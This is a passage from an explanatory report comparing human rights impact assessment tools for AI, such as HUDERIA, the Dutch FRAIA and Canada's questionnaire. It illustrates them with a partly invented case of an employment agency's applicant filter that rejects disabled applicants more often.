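| ISO/IEC 42005 | Topics such as fairness, privacy and safety | Partly, as effects on society | Consultation where relevant |
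| UNESCO's assessment | Ethical principles that include human rights | Partly | Engagement with stakeholders |

The range of rights a tool covers affects what assessors are likely to find. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI could affect others too. It is therefore safer to use a tool that starts from the whole Charter or all of human rights law than one that starts from the rights in the AI Act.

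HUDERIA is the only one of the seven to treat democracy and the rule of law as separate subjects. Mantelero deliberately leaves democracy out as too hard to measure. The Dutch tool offers a reasonable compromise. The team considers whether the algorithm could have unwanted effects on society, such as loss of trust in public institutions, and how acceptable those effects would be, but does not have to quantify them. That is probably enough for an applicant filter, but HUDERIA's fuller treatment would be worth the extra work for a system that ranks political news.

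Only Canada's tool requires publication of the full results. In the Netherlands, the responsible minister told parliament that the ministry recommends the FRAIA and encourages organisations to publish it in the national Algorithm Register. The parliamentary paper, published on Officiële bekendmakingen, adds that the ministry was exploring whether to make a human rights assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm.

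### Regional bodies outside Europe

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the region's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. An annex contains a risk assessment template, in which an organisation answers questions about its internal governance, how much human involvement its decisions need, how it manages data and models, and how it communicates with users. The guide draws heavily on Singapore's earlier framework for companies.

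The template would be useful to the employment agency because the agency would have to consider how likely and how serious a wrong rejection is before deciding how closely staff should check the filter. But the template starts from seven principles, such as transparency, fairness and security, and does not take the organisation through a list of human rights. An agency could complete it carefully without considering whether a rejected applicant can challenge the decision before an independent body. It is best understood as a guide to responsible management that covers some human rights concerns.

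As of mid-2025, Africa's regional bodies had adopted policy on AI but, as far as is publicly known, no assessment tool. The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is a plan for governments. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the African Charter, passed Resolution 473 in February 2021. The resolution calls on states to keep AI compatible with human rights and commits the Commission to study the subject. Neither document gives agencies a form or method for assessing a particular system.

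The position in the Americas was similar. The Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights have many standards on discrimination, privacy and the conduct of companies, which an assessor could apply to AI. By mid-2025, however, neither they nor their parent body, the Organization of American States, was publicly known to have issued an AI assessment tool. The Inter-American Development Bank lists Canada's questionnaire in its catalogue of open-source tools as *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The bank is a lender, so its listing does not make the questionnaire a regional human rights standard.

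An African or Latin American ministry can use UNESCO's assessment, which was designed for member states worldwide, or adapt HUDERIA. A method is easier to borrow than the law behind it, because protected rights differ by region. The African Charter, for example, protects the rights of peoples as well as individuals, so an assessor in Kenya who relied on the EU Charter's list would miss peoples' rights.

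### The case for fixed questionnaires

Fixed questions make oversight easier. Canada's departments all answer the same ones, and anyone can read the results on the Open Government Portal and see which answers led to each impact level. The published assessments include one for a staffing pilot with Knockri, a product for evaluating job candidates, and one for tools that help process applications by privately sponsored refugees. Departments also cannot choose the consequences of each level, because a directive sets them.

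A fixed list of questions can also force people to examine issues they would rather avoid. If DUO had been asked "Have you compared the results for students with and without a migration background?", the honest answer would have been no. If it had instead been asked whether the rule contained any bias, the developers could have replied in good faith that it did not use ethnicity.

A drawback of scoring is that the result depends on decisions readers seldom see. In Canada's questionnaire, the questions about data can add up to 55 points and the questions about impact to 52, out of a total of 169 for risk. This counts data slightly more than effects on people, and a different choice of weights would move some systems to another level. More seriously, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On a question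 about risk, a department that has never investigated a problem can therefore receive fewer points than one that has investigated and found it.

Fixed questionnaires also change. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, 21 fewer in total than the current version. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat adjusted the scoring as it added questions. These changes were probably improvements, but two systems assessed several years apart may have received the same impact level under different questions and scoring.

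### The case for flexible guidance

A questionnaire covers the harms its designers anticipated, and AI systems keep producing others. With generative AI, for example, a public body that builds a service on a supplier's language model usually cannot find out what data the supplier used to train it, and staff may use the same chatbot for a dozen different tasks. Gerards and colleagues advise such a body to assess concrete uses, each with its own purpose, and to consider how to keep staff from using the model in other ways. A team can do this with open questions, but on a fixed form it would have to answer much of the technical part with "unknown".

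Discussion also has benefits of its own. Julia Straatman, one of the Dutch tool's developers, lists three in an interview published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024): the organisation makes an informed decision together, it has a record of how it reached that decision, and its staff become more aware of the ethical side. A score also provides a record, but an official can produce one alone in an afternoon, without any discussion.

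ECNL calls the temptation to reduce a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to a checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) likewise presents the Dutch government's tool as an aid to dialogue and decision-making, not a simple checklist. Both organisations still use prepared questions, which make up most of the Dutch tool and appear as a questionnaire in ECNL's guide. The objection is to treating the completed form as the decision. A team can answer the same questions as every other public body, but it still has to explain in its own words why the answers justify going ahead.

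Fixed questions with open answers seem the best design for a single public authority. This format prevents the team from skipping an awkward subject and lets outsiders compare assessments. Comparing them takes longer than reading a score because someone has to read the reasons. A regulator with hundreds of assessments would still need a few standard facts to decide which to read first.

### What HUDERIA gains and loses by its flexibility

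HUDERIA is more flexible than the Dutch tool. Its detailed part, the Model, lists risk factors and examples. The Council of Europe states that these are meant to "inspire customised approaches" and are neither examples of "best practices" nor "minimum standards".

There are good reasons not to set minimum standards in the Model. The Council of Europe's members have different laws, administrations and budgets, so a text with such standards would probably have been harder to agree on and slower to update. A small charity can use a few questions from the Model without hiring a consultant, and a national tax authority can build a full scoring system around it. Not labelling the Model "best practice" also usefully warns organisations that checking every risk factor on the list doesn't mean they have done enough, since the list is only illustrative.

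The drawback is that readers learn very little from the statement "we used HUDERIA". Imagine two employment agencies that buy the same applicant filter. One interviews people whom the filter rejected, rates each harm numerically and publishes the findings. The other holds one internal meeting, describes the risk as moderate and skips the engagement process. Both have used HUDERIA, but if their conclusions differ, an outsider cannot tell whether the filter is more dangerous at one agency or whether one agency assessed it more thoroughly.

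The Model's examples do not solve this problem. The Model calls the number of people affected "moderate" for a regional employment agency that uses machine learning to filter about 10,000 applicants a year, and "large" for a health insurer's system that covers about 1.2 million policyholders. But it sets no boundary between the two, so an agency with 200,000 applicants could defend either label.

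This loss is tolerable for a first assessment by one organisation, because the main aim is to find out what could go wrong and change it. It is a serious weakness if a government wants to know which of its agencies runs the riskiest systems. It is also a serious weakness if a purchaser wants to make a proper assessment a condition of a contract, because a clause requiring "an assessment under HUDERIA" would be almost impossible to breach.

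Governments can recover much of the comparability. The Methodology allows domestic law or policy to supply more detailed definitions for rating risk. A labour ministry could instruct all its job centres to use the same size categories, consult rejected applicants and publish a summary. The centres' assessments would then be comparable with one another, but not with those from a country that made different choices.

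In the EU, the AI Office's template will cover part of this work once it is final. The employment agency can use a fuller, more flexible tool for the discussion and transfer the results to the template. The revised Dutch tool is well suited to this because it marks the questions that correspond to a requirement of Article 27. An agency that works in English should check which version it has, because the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) translates the first version, which has four parts and predates the AI Act.

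For this agency, the Dutch tool is weakest on involving applicants, which it covers in little more than one question. Gerards and colleagues suggest using a panel or interest group, or borrowing HUDERIA's stakeholder engagement process. That process has five steps, but the April 2026 edition of HUDERIA lacks the detailed questions for them.

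## Describing the system and its risk factors

Context-based risk analysis (COBRA), the first element of HUDERIA, has four steps. A team collects the basic facts about the system (preliminary scoping), looks for features that make harm more likely (analysis of risk factors), lists the possible effects on rights and institutions (mapping), and decides how much more work the system needs (triage). The Council of Europe recommends that the team include both technical and non-technical members. The team can do much of the scoping from existing documents, such as the project's business case.

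### The employment agency's filter

The following case illustrates the steps and builds on HUDERIA's example of a regional employment agency, where about 10,000 applicants a year compete for short-term public-sector contracts. The agency uses a classifier, a model that has learned from past cases how to sort new ones. The other details are invented.

The agency wants to buy the classifier because its staff take weeks to read the applications, and some contracts last only three months. Before buying it, the agency tests it on last year's 10,000 applications without acting on the results. The classifier passes 7,000 applicants on to staff and filters out 3,000. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,200 had declared a disability on a separate form that the classifier does not use. The classifier filters out 540 of these 1,200.

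In the trial, the classifier filtered out 45% of the applicants with a disability, compared with 28% of the others (2,460 of 8,800). At the lower rate, it would have filtered out about 335 disabled applicants, roughly 205 fewer a year. The trial does not show why the rates differ, and some of those people may have lacked a qualification that the job required. The agency could also have missed the difference, because disabled people make up 18% of those filtered out, which looks unremarkable without knowing that they are 12% of applicants.

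### Preliminary scoping

The agency's scoping record follows the Council of Europe's list of what to find out.

| What to record | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and context | To fill short-term public-sector contracts faster, for every vacancy in the region |
| Components | The supplier's classifier, the online application form, and the screen on which staff see the applications that pass |
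| Data | Work history, qualifications and availability; the model learned from past hiring decisions by the agency and the supplier's other customers |
| Checks for bias so far | The supplier says the model does not use disability; the agency's trial found rejection rates of 45% and 28% |
| Human intervention | Staff read the 7,000 applications that pass; the software sends the other 3,000 people a standard rejection |
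| People affected | 10,000 applicants a year, including 1,200 with a disability and an unknown number with gaps in their work history; also the agency's staff |
| Responsibilities | The supplier maintains the model and the head of recruitment decides how to use it; nobody is responsible for finding wrongful rejections |

The team also makes a first, rough list of possible harms, which it develops in the mapping step.

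Assessments often describe the model at this stage but leave out the decision it informs. An engineer might write that the system "predicts the suitability of applicants", which is true but of little use to an assessor. Under the present plan, an applicant with a low score loses the chance of a job without anyone reading the application. If the agency used the same model to choose the order in which staff read all 10,000 applications, that applicant would instead wait longer for an answer. At DUO, a description of the model alone would have left out the staff's choice of whom to visit.

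The last entry in the record is easy to fill with job titles. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (2022), the Alan Turing Institute's proposal from which HUDERIA developed, includes more searching questions. For example, it requires the project team to consider whether anyone could trace a harm back to a responsible person, and how the team will keep control over parts it buys from outside. The agency can name who maintains the model and who approved its use, but neither person is responsible for noticing if the software wrongly rejects a qualified welder.

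### Risk factors

A risk factor is associated with a higher chance of harm but does not necessarily cause it. The Turing Institute's proposal separated "circumstantial" factors, which come from the surroundings and are hard to control, from "modifiable" ones, which come from how people build and use the system. For the agency, past discrimination in hiring is a circumstantial factor, and its plan to leave 3,000 applications unread is a modifiable one.

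The Council of Europe instead sorts the factors by context. COBRA Resources A, B and C list questions about the system's application, its design and development, and its deployment. The table gives some of the questions that matter most for the agency, partly in the Council of Europe's words.

| Context | Question | The agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application (A.1.2) | "Will the AI system perform a high-impact function", whatever the sector? | Yes, it affects who gets paid work |
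| Application (A.4.1) | Do the sector and the training data contain "patterns of discrimination, inequality, bias or inaccuracies"? | Probably, since the model learned from past hiring decisions |
| Design (B.1.1) | "What other approaches besides building the AI system" could meet the need? | A simple check for required qualifications, or extra staff at busy times; nobody has compared them |
| Design (B.3.1) | Has anyone dealt with "the flaws and risks of the system being replaced"? | No, the agency has never examined its staff's own rejections |
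| Design (B.5.1) | Are the data "sufficiently representative of the persons and groups affected"? | The supplier says so but gives no figures |
| Deployment (C.4.1) | Do operators have enough training to understand the system's limitations and step in? | The supplier offers half a day on how to use the screen |
| Deployment (C.7.1) | Does the system "directly take, review or substantially inform decisions"? | It takes the decision for 3,000 people a year |

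#### Application

The first question identifies systems that perform high-stakes tasks in ordinary settings. The Council of Europe gives the example of a civil service recruitment tool, where nobody's physical safety is at stake but the tool could still harm people in vulnerable situations. An agency that considered only sectors such as healthcare and transport might wrongly conclude that its recruitment tool was harmless.

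Other questions in Resources A concern scale, including how long the effects could last. The effects may outlast the three-month contracts. If the classifier counts gaps in employment against applicants, each rejection lengthens the gap and makes the next rejection more likely. A disabled applicant who applies four times a year could have a lower chance each time.

#### Design and development

The agency cannot judge the 45% figure properly until it knows how its staff treated the same applicants. If they turned away half of those with a disability, the classifier would be an improvement, though it might still be unlawful. If they turned away 30%, the classifier would be worse than the staff. The agency can work this out from last year's files without the supplier's help.

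The agency depends on the supplier for answers to most other questions about design, and relying on the supplier's account is another frequent failure. Even if the supplier truthfully states that the model does not use disability, an employment gap can act as a proxy (a piece of information that stands in for another), because illness and disability often interrupt people's careers. The agency should therefore ask the supplier for rejection and error rates for different groups, and ask whose applications were used to measure them.

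A single accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose a filter misjudged 5% of applicants without a disability and 25% of those with one. Among the agency's 10,000 applicants it would make 740 mistakes, so the supplier could truthfully advertise it as 92.6% accurate. The Council of Europe also wants teams to distinguish between types of error. Passing an unsuitable applicant wastes the few minutes a staff member spends reading the application, but rejecting a suitable one denies that person the chance of a job.

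Many organisations could get these answers before they sign a contract but would struggle to get them afterwards. Once the agency has paid for the classifier, comparing it with a simple qualifications check has little practical use. The supplier may have no duty to hand over its test results, and may charge extra for a screen that lets staff see and reverse rejections. An agency that starts its assessment after procurement can still find problems, but has much less power to get them fixed. It is better to do the scoping first and put the unanswered questions into the call for tenders.

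Resources B also cover later reuse. For example, the regional benefits office might ask for the classifier's results to help decide who is making a real effort to find work. This new use would carry different risks, so the agency would need to update or repeat the assessment.

#### Deployment

Staff make the final choice among the 7,000 applicants who pass the classifier, so the agency might describe its process as having a "human in the loop". But staff do not see the applications that the classifier rejects and cannot reverse those rejections, so their oversight does nothing for the 540 disabled applicants. Even for the applications that staff do see, the Council of Europe warns of "illusory" oversight, in which staff nominally supervise a system but in practice accept its output.

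*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. FRA found that interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, and warns that it cannot be the only one. Training would help the deploying agency's staff question a doubtful score, but they also need access to the rejected applications.

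Staff have rights too, and Resources C include a question about them. If managers used the software's records to see how often each employee overruled it, employees might feel pressured and stop overruling it, which would weaken the oversight they are supposed to provide.

### Triage

After mapping the possible impacts and making a first estimate of their severity and probability, the team decides what to do next. The Council of Europe describes several possible outcomes:

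- The system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or the effects are insignificant or unlikely. The team can stop the assessment.
- The system is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the organisation drops it for that reason, the assessment also ends.
- The system could have serious impacts. The team may then need to consult affected people, carry out the full risk and impact assessment and plan safeguards.

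At this point the team also makes an initial judgement about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, using a short list that HUDERIA calls the "zero questions".

HUDERIA has no score or number of people above which a full assessment is necessary. The Turing Institute's proposal was much more prescriptive. Software would have turned a team's answers into a report that labelled risk factors "prohibitive", "major" or "moderate" and listed actions to take. A team that said its sector included vulnerable groups who might suffer disproportionately would automatically have received a "major" warning. The proposal also scored the number of people affected in bands. The lowest band ended at 10,000, so one more applicant would have moved the employment agency into the next band.

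The Council of Europe left the choice of method to authorities and project teams, because suitable approaches vary with the law, the industry and the system. Its own examples show why a threshold based on the number of people affected would be risky. In one, a local charity with 60 employees uses a chatbot to tell survivors of domestic violence about their rights and available shelters, and the Council classes the number of people affected as "small". A wrong address could put a survivor in danger, while a system that slightly delays letters to a million people might do no serious harm. The Council also wants to spare organisations unnecessary work on low-risk systems. If an agency had to consult the public about its spelling checker, it would probably have less time to assess its applicant filter.

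### Can a team assess itself out of further work?

The people who want to use a system may also be the ones who decide that it needs no further assessment. They have a deadline, and a finding of "low risk" saves them months. ECNL (2021) raised a related concern about the EU's plans for AI regulation, warning of an incentive to classify systems as low risk to avoid further rules. It wanted a regulator or independent expert, rather than the developers, to oversee human rights impact assessments.

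A team can also reach the wrong answer in good faith. None of the people FRA interviewed about AI in employment mentioned the right to engage in work. Most interviewees thought mainly of data protection and discrimination. The interviews are too few to represent all employers, but they suggest how a recruitment team might check its data security, note that the model does not use disability data, and stop there, believing it had done enough. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise.

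A fixed threshold would only partly solve this, because someone still has to apply it. FRA cites a 2023 review of more than 100 business AI systems by the German organisation Applied AI, which used the risk categories in a draft of the AI Act. For 40% of the systems, the reviewers could not tell whether the risk was high or low. The Turing Institute's automatic warnings would likewise have depended on a project team admitting that vulnerable people might suffer.

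In the EU, the objection is less serious for systems that the AI Act clearly covers. From December 2027, the agency will need a fundamental rights impact assessment for its filter whatever its COBRA team decides, although it will also carry out that assessment itself. The objection is strongest for systems outside the Act. A triage team at DUO could truthfully have written that its rule was simple, did not use ethnicity and left the final choice to staff, and then ended the assessment there.

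The best approach combines a minimum rule with judgement. A government could require a full assessment of any system that helps decide who gets a job, a benefit or a home, and leave triage to the teams in other cases. HUDERIA leaves room for such a rule. Someone outside the project should also approve any decision to stop an assessment, with the reasons given in writing. This would take little effort and make it harder to stop an assessment just to meet a deadline.

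The employment agency's team chooses a full assessment, including consultation with disabled applicants. It cannot call the impact insignificant, because the software alone would turn away 3,000 people a year and the trial found a large gap that nobody can explain. It also has no grounds to abandon the filter yet, because the gap may have a lawful explanation or a technical remedy. The team records that it does not know how often staff rejected the same groups, and asks the supplier which parts of the 540 applications led to rejection. The agency will not sign the contract until it has answers to both questions.

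## Finding which rights and institutions are affected

In COBRA's mapping step, the employment agency's team uses its description of the filter and its list of risk factors to identify impacts. For example, one fact about the system is that staff do not see rejected applications. The impact is that a qualified applicant loses the chance of a job and has no practical way to get the mistake corrected.

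The Council of Europe divides this step into three tasks. The team first works out whether the system operates close to decisions or actions that affect people, then identifies the areas of concern, and finally describes each impact and how it differs between groups. The team records benefits as well as harms, since a system can distribute benefits unfairly. Faster hiring, for example, helps only the applicants who pass the filter.

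An entry such as "risk to non-discrimination" is too vague to act on. If the entry instead reads "the filter may mark down career gaps and so reject disabled applicants who could do the job", the team knows what to check and what it might have to change.

### The Council of Europe's two lists

COBRA Resources E describes 17 areas of concern. The first 15 are physical and mental integrity, liberty and movement, justice, privacy, equality, religion and belief, expression, assembly and association, property, education, culture and science, labour, health and social security, children, and the environment. The last two are democracy and the rule of law. Each entry briefly describes the area, gives examples of what AI could do, and cites treaty articles.

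Resources F starts from the sector and lists the areas most likely to matter there. The right-hand column below shows areas an assessor could reasonably add.

| Sector in Resources F | Areas listed | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Public employment, including recruitment | Integrity and dignity, privacy, equality, association, labour, health and social security | Justice; democracy |
| Family life and social care, including public benefits | Integrity and dignity, privacy, equality, religion and belief, property, health and social security, children | Justice; rule of law |
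| Media | Equality, religion and belief, expression, association, education, culture, children, democracy | Privacy, if the system profiles readers |

The first row covers the employment agency. If the team follows the reference to labour back to Resources E, it finds a warning about "biased, opaque or unfair labour practices" in hiring and two articles of the EU Charter, on the right to engage in work and on access to job placement services. A recruitment team might well not have thought of either article.

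But the row leaves out justice, which in Resources E includes the right to an effective remedy and covers public bodies whose decisions affect important parts of people's lives. A team that relied only on the row could overlook the 3,000 people who receive a standard rejection and cannot find out why. The same gap would have mattered at DUO, whose student grants could fall under public benefits or public education. Neither of those rows includes justice or the rule of law, although students' difficulty in challenging DUO's decisions was a large part of the harm.

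Some differences between rows are hard to explain. The row for private-sector employment includes physical liberty and education, which the public row does not, but leaves out dignity, association and health. The Council of Europe describes both lists as illustrative, so it is safest to start with the sector row and then read through all 17 areas. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights warns that AI can affect virtually all fundamental rights. Its *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI verordening* (2025) adds that no checklist can cover the protection of these rights, because an assessor must consider a particular system and its effects on particular people.

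### How the lists compare with the EU Charter

The Charter sets out its rights in 50 articles, and Resources E cites 40 of them. The ten missing articles include those on the right to life, asylum, protection against deportation, and consumer protection. HUDERIA still addresses some of these subjects. Resources E cites the European Convention for the right to life, and Resources F has a row on migration. Still, an agency that uses HUDERIA to prepare a FRIA should check the ten articles separately.

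The list in Recital 48 of the AI Act has larger gaps. Lasek-Markey and Hogan counted 23 rights in it, but freedom of thought, social security and the right to vote are missing. An assessor who worked only from this list could examine a welfare system without considering the right to social security.

HUDERIA also draws on treaties that go further than the Charter. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens access to public service in their country, including public jobs, on general terms of equality. The Charter has no general equivalent. The right matters to the employment agency because it is filling public-sector contracts. It is easy to miss because Resources E cites the article under democracy, where the description mentions access to "government services" but not government jobs.

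### Harm without an identifiable victim

Human rights law usually starts with a person who can show that someone interfered with their right. With some harms, no one can show this, because the harm falls on an institution or on public debate, or because each individual loses very little. HUDERIA therefore treats democracy and the rule of law as separate areas.

Suppose a ministry receives 40,000 responses to a public consultation on disability benefits and uses a language model to summarise them. The summary covers the common arguments accurately but omits unusual ones, including most of the detailed personal accounts. The minister then makes a decision based on a distorted picture of what the public said, although no respondent has much of a complaint, because everyone was free to respond and the ministry never had to follow anyone's advice. Someone would have to compare the summary with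 the responses as a whole to discover the distortion.

Software that assigns cases to judges, for example, can affect the rule of law. If an official adjusted it so that most cases against the government went to three judges out of thirty who were sympathetic to the government, each judgment might still be legally defensible. A person who lost would see only their own judge and decision, while the pattern would be visible only across hundreds of cases. The manipulation would damage the court's independence and public confidence in it.

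Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue that a FRIA, as conceived in the AI Act, cannot assess such effects on the political framework that guarantees individual rights. The wording of Article 27 supports them, since it covers risks to people and groups and does not mention institutions. HUDERIA's two extra areas can fill this gap, but they can also lead to vague entries such as "may undermine trust in democracy", which could be written about almost any system. A useful entry names the institution or process at risk and the evidence that would reveal the harm, as in the two examples above.

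Harms to individuals can also build up across organisations. The Council of Europe suggests considering what happens when a system operates alongside others that do the same job. Five human recruiters would probably make different mistakes about the same applicant. But if five agencies bought the same software to filter applicants, all five could turn away an applicant it misjudged, while each agency's assessment would record only one rejection.

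### When the law permits an interference

An AI system can affect a right without violating it. A few rights are *absolute*, meaning that no purpose can justify interfering with them. The main examples are the bans on slavery and on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Most rights are *qualified*, meaning that a state may restrict them under certain conditions. These include privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly. Some rights fall in between. For example, the European Convention allows detention only in the situations it lists.

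Courts apply a test with several stages to qualified rights, and an interference must pass every stage. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets out the EU version, and the European Court of Human Rights uses a similar one.

| Stage | Question | At the employment agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a clear and accessible law allow the interference? | The law lets the agency select applicants, but the team must check that it can leave rejections to software |
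| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose one that the law recognises? | Filling short contracts promptly should qualify |
| Suitability | Will the measure help to achieve the aim? | Staff would still read 7,000 of 10,000 applications, so the filter would cut their reading by about 30% |
| Necessity | Would something less intrusive work as well? | Possibly a simple check for required qualifications, or temporary staff at busy times |
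| Proportionality in the narrow sense | Is the benefit worth the cost to the right? | The time saved must outweigh roughly 205 extra rejections of disabled applicants a year |

Lawyers often call the last three stages together "proportionality". The Charter also protects the *essence* of each right, so a measure that leaves nothing of a right in practice fails, no matter how useful it is.

The agency's case looks weak at the necessity stage. If reading all the applications takes ten working days, the filter saves three. Hiring a few temporary staff might save as much time without rejecting any applications unread.

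Equality law has its own version of the test. If an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or disability, the law allows only narrow exceptions. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group, as DUO's did, is easier to justify. Marking down career gaps would probably count as such a rule, so the agency would have to explain why an unbroken work history matters for a three-month contract.

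More specific legislation may settle the matter before anyone weighs interests. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Unless one of these exceptions applies, the agency's plan to send 3,000 automatic rejections is unlawful, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

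### Is harm a matter of degree?

Risk management and human rights law can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. A risk manager estimates how bad a harm would be and how likely it is, reduces the largest risks first, and accepts what remains below some level. A human rights lawyer considers whether the law permits the interference at all. If the agency kept applicants' health records for ten years without a legal reason and nobody ever opened them, the risk of harm would be low, but the agency would still be violating the applicants' rights. Conversely, an unqualified applicant who is fairly rejected may suffer a good deal without any violation.

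*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* defends the use of risk management. When a new technology brings both large benefits and large dangers, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. A procedure for doing so can stop a harmful product before it reaches the market, whereas a court usually rules only after the damage is done. Before deployment, an organisation can assess only possible interferences with rights, and if its staff is limited, it needs to know which to deal with first. The article also acknowledges that the AI Act follows an "acceptable risk" model, which allows some side effects for the sake of innovation and gives limited attention to fundamental rights.

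The objection based on rights law is that "acceptable" is the wrong standard. Lasek-Markey and Hogan discuss work by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, who point out that the EU's Court of Justice can find a violation without proof of harm. A risk calculation can also make a serious wrong to a few people look tolerable when many others benefit greatly, which is what rights exist to prevent. If the agency multiplied the number of disabled applicants wrongly rejected by an average loss, the result might be smaller than the value of the staff time saved, but that would not make the rejections lawful.

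Risk methods are better for deciding where to look and what to fix first, because at that stage the team is dealing with uncertain events. They are a poor way to decide whether a known interference with a right is lawful, and a low risk score should never settle that question.

### How assessment tools combine the two

Malgieri and Santos try to combine the approaches by treating interference as a spectrum from minor inconvenience to flagrant violation. They would place each case on the spectrum by its intensity, duration, scale and importance to society. HUDERIA combines the approaches more loosely. It rates impacts by severity and probability, but a team can also stop at triage if the system is incompatible with human rights, and must consider its legal obligations when it plans safeguards. HUDERIA gives no legal test for incompatibility, so the team needs a lawyer who knows one.

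The revised Dutch tool, the FRAIA by Gerards and colleagues, has a clearer order. The team brainstorms which rights the algorithm might affect, then narrows the list to those it realistically will. A lawyer checks these rights against specific legislation, such as data protection and equal treatment law, and against any court decisions that contain concrete criteria. If this check settles whether the interference is justified, the team moves on to the final part of the assessment.

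The team rates the interference as light, medium or serious only if the law leaves the question open. It considers how close the affected part of the right is to basic values such as autonomy and equality, and how much of the right would remain. The 2022 version, published by the Government of the Netherlands, uses Covid-19 restrictions on movement as examples. A full lockdown counts as serious, a partial lockdown as medium, and a duty to give notice of an event as light.

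The rating then determines how strong the case for the algorithm has to be. A serious interference requires an algorithm that is likely to be very effective and has no real alternative, while a small improvement may justify a light interference. The team considers effectiveness first, then alternatives. If either step shows that using the algorithm would be unreasonable, the team is told to go "back to the drawing board". The wider weighing of interests comes last, and Gerards and colleagues concede that it can never be entirely rational, because there is no objective way to compare cost savings with privacy or environmental damage.

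This combination is sensible because a more serious interference needs more justification, but even a slight one needs some. Its weakness is that the questions have no separate step for absolute rights. The guidance suggests that a slight interference with a very important part of a right will often count as "medium". That would be wrong for degrading treatment, which is never permissible, and the tool depends on the lawyer to notice this at the earlier stage.

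### People whom single categories miss

Even a careful team can choose the wrong groups to compare. Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue that impact assessments tend to overlook *intersectional* discrimination, in which several characteristics together put someone at a disadvantage that none of them explains alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed the idea, arguing that women, for example, do not all experience discrimination in the same way.

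Suppose that women make up half of the agency's applicants with a disability and half of those without one, and that the trial produced these results.

| Applicants | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 330 of 600 (55%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| Without a disability | 1,170 of 4,400 (27%) | 1,290 of 4,400 (29%) |
| All | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) |

Comparing women with men shows no difference. Comparing applicants by disability shows the gap of 45% to 28%, but the team has to look at sex and disability together to see that disabled women fare much worse than disabled men. One possible reason is that some disabled women have career gaps from both illness and childcare.

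EU courts offer limited help with such cases. In *Parris* (2016), a lecturer in Dublin wanted a survivor's pension for his male partner. The pension scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60, and Irish law had not allowed this couple to do either by then. The Court of Justice found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, age or the two combined. Lasek-Markey and Hogan also cite a series of cases about Muslim women dismissed for wearing headscarves, in which the Court did not recognise combined discrimination on grounds of religion and gender.

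An assessor can go further than the Court. Lasek-Markey and Hogan suggest that an assessment based on harm could protect people whom the courts are reluctant to recognise, which is a good argument for keeping some risk-based thinking in the process. But each extra characteristic makes the groups smaller. If only twelve applicants are disabled women over 55 from a minority background, eight rejections among them prove very little. The team should then read the eight applications instead of calculating a percentage.

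Vulnerability can also come from a person's situation rather than a protected characteristic. Lasek-Markey and Hogan draw on the legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman, who argues that everyone is vulnerable at some point in life and that the law wrongly takes a competent, independent adult as its model. But if everyone is vulnerable, an assessor cannot use the idea to decide whom to consider first. The European Court of Human Rights uses a narrower version that concentrates on marginalised groups and is easier to apply. At the agency, assessors could use it to focus on people who have been out of work for years. Resources E already lists employment status as an example of a protected characteristic.

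### The employment agency's map

The team goes through the 17 areas and records five main impacts. Three of them match the groups of rights that the 2022 Dutch tool recommends checking for every algorithm: equal treatment, data protection, and procedural rights including good administration.

| Right | How the filter could affect it | What the team must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | It rejects disabled applicants, and especially disabled women, more often than others | Which criteria cause the gap, and whether the jobs require them |
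| Work | Qualified people lose access to paid contracts, and a longer career gap may harm their next application | How many of the 3,000 rejected applicants were qualified |
| Data protection | Software alone makes a significant decision about each rejected person, and career gaps may reveal illness | Whether an exception to the GDPR's ban applies |
| Effective remedy | A standard rejection gives no reasons, so applicants cannot tell whether they have grounds to complain | What reasons the supplier's software can provide, and who could review a rejection |
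| Equal access to public employment | A commercial product decides who is considered for public jobs | Whether its criteria match the published requirements for each job |

The team can start on the second row without the supplier. If staff read a random sample of 300 rejected applications and find 60 qualified applicants, the filter is probably rejecting around 600 qualified people a year.

The same rejection can appear in all five rows. The team should count it as one victim but keep the rows separate, because each may need a different remedy. If the supplier stopped the model from penalising career gaps, the disparity between disabled and other applicants might disappear, but rejected applicants would still receive no reasons. If staff reviewed every rejection, the decisions might no longer be fully automated, but they could repeat the discrimination found in the hiring records used to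 train the model.

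## Involving the people affected

HUDERIA's second element, the stakeholder engagement process, is optional. After triage, a team decides whether to run it, and how extensively, based on the risks it has found. The main purpose is to better inform the later risk assessment with the views of people who might be harmed. The employment agency's team, none of whom has ever applied for a job as a disabled person, has already chosen to consult disabled applicants.

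### The five steps

| Step | What the team produces | At the employment agency |
|---|---|---|
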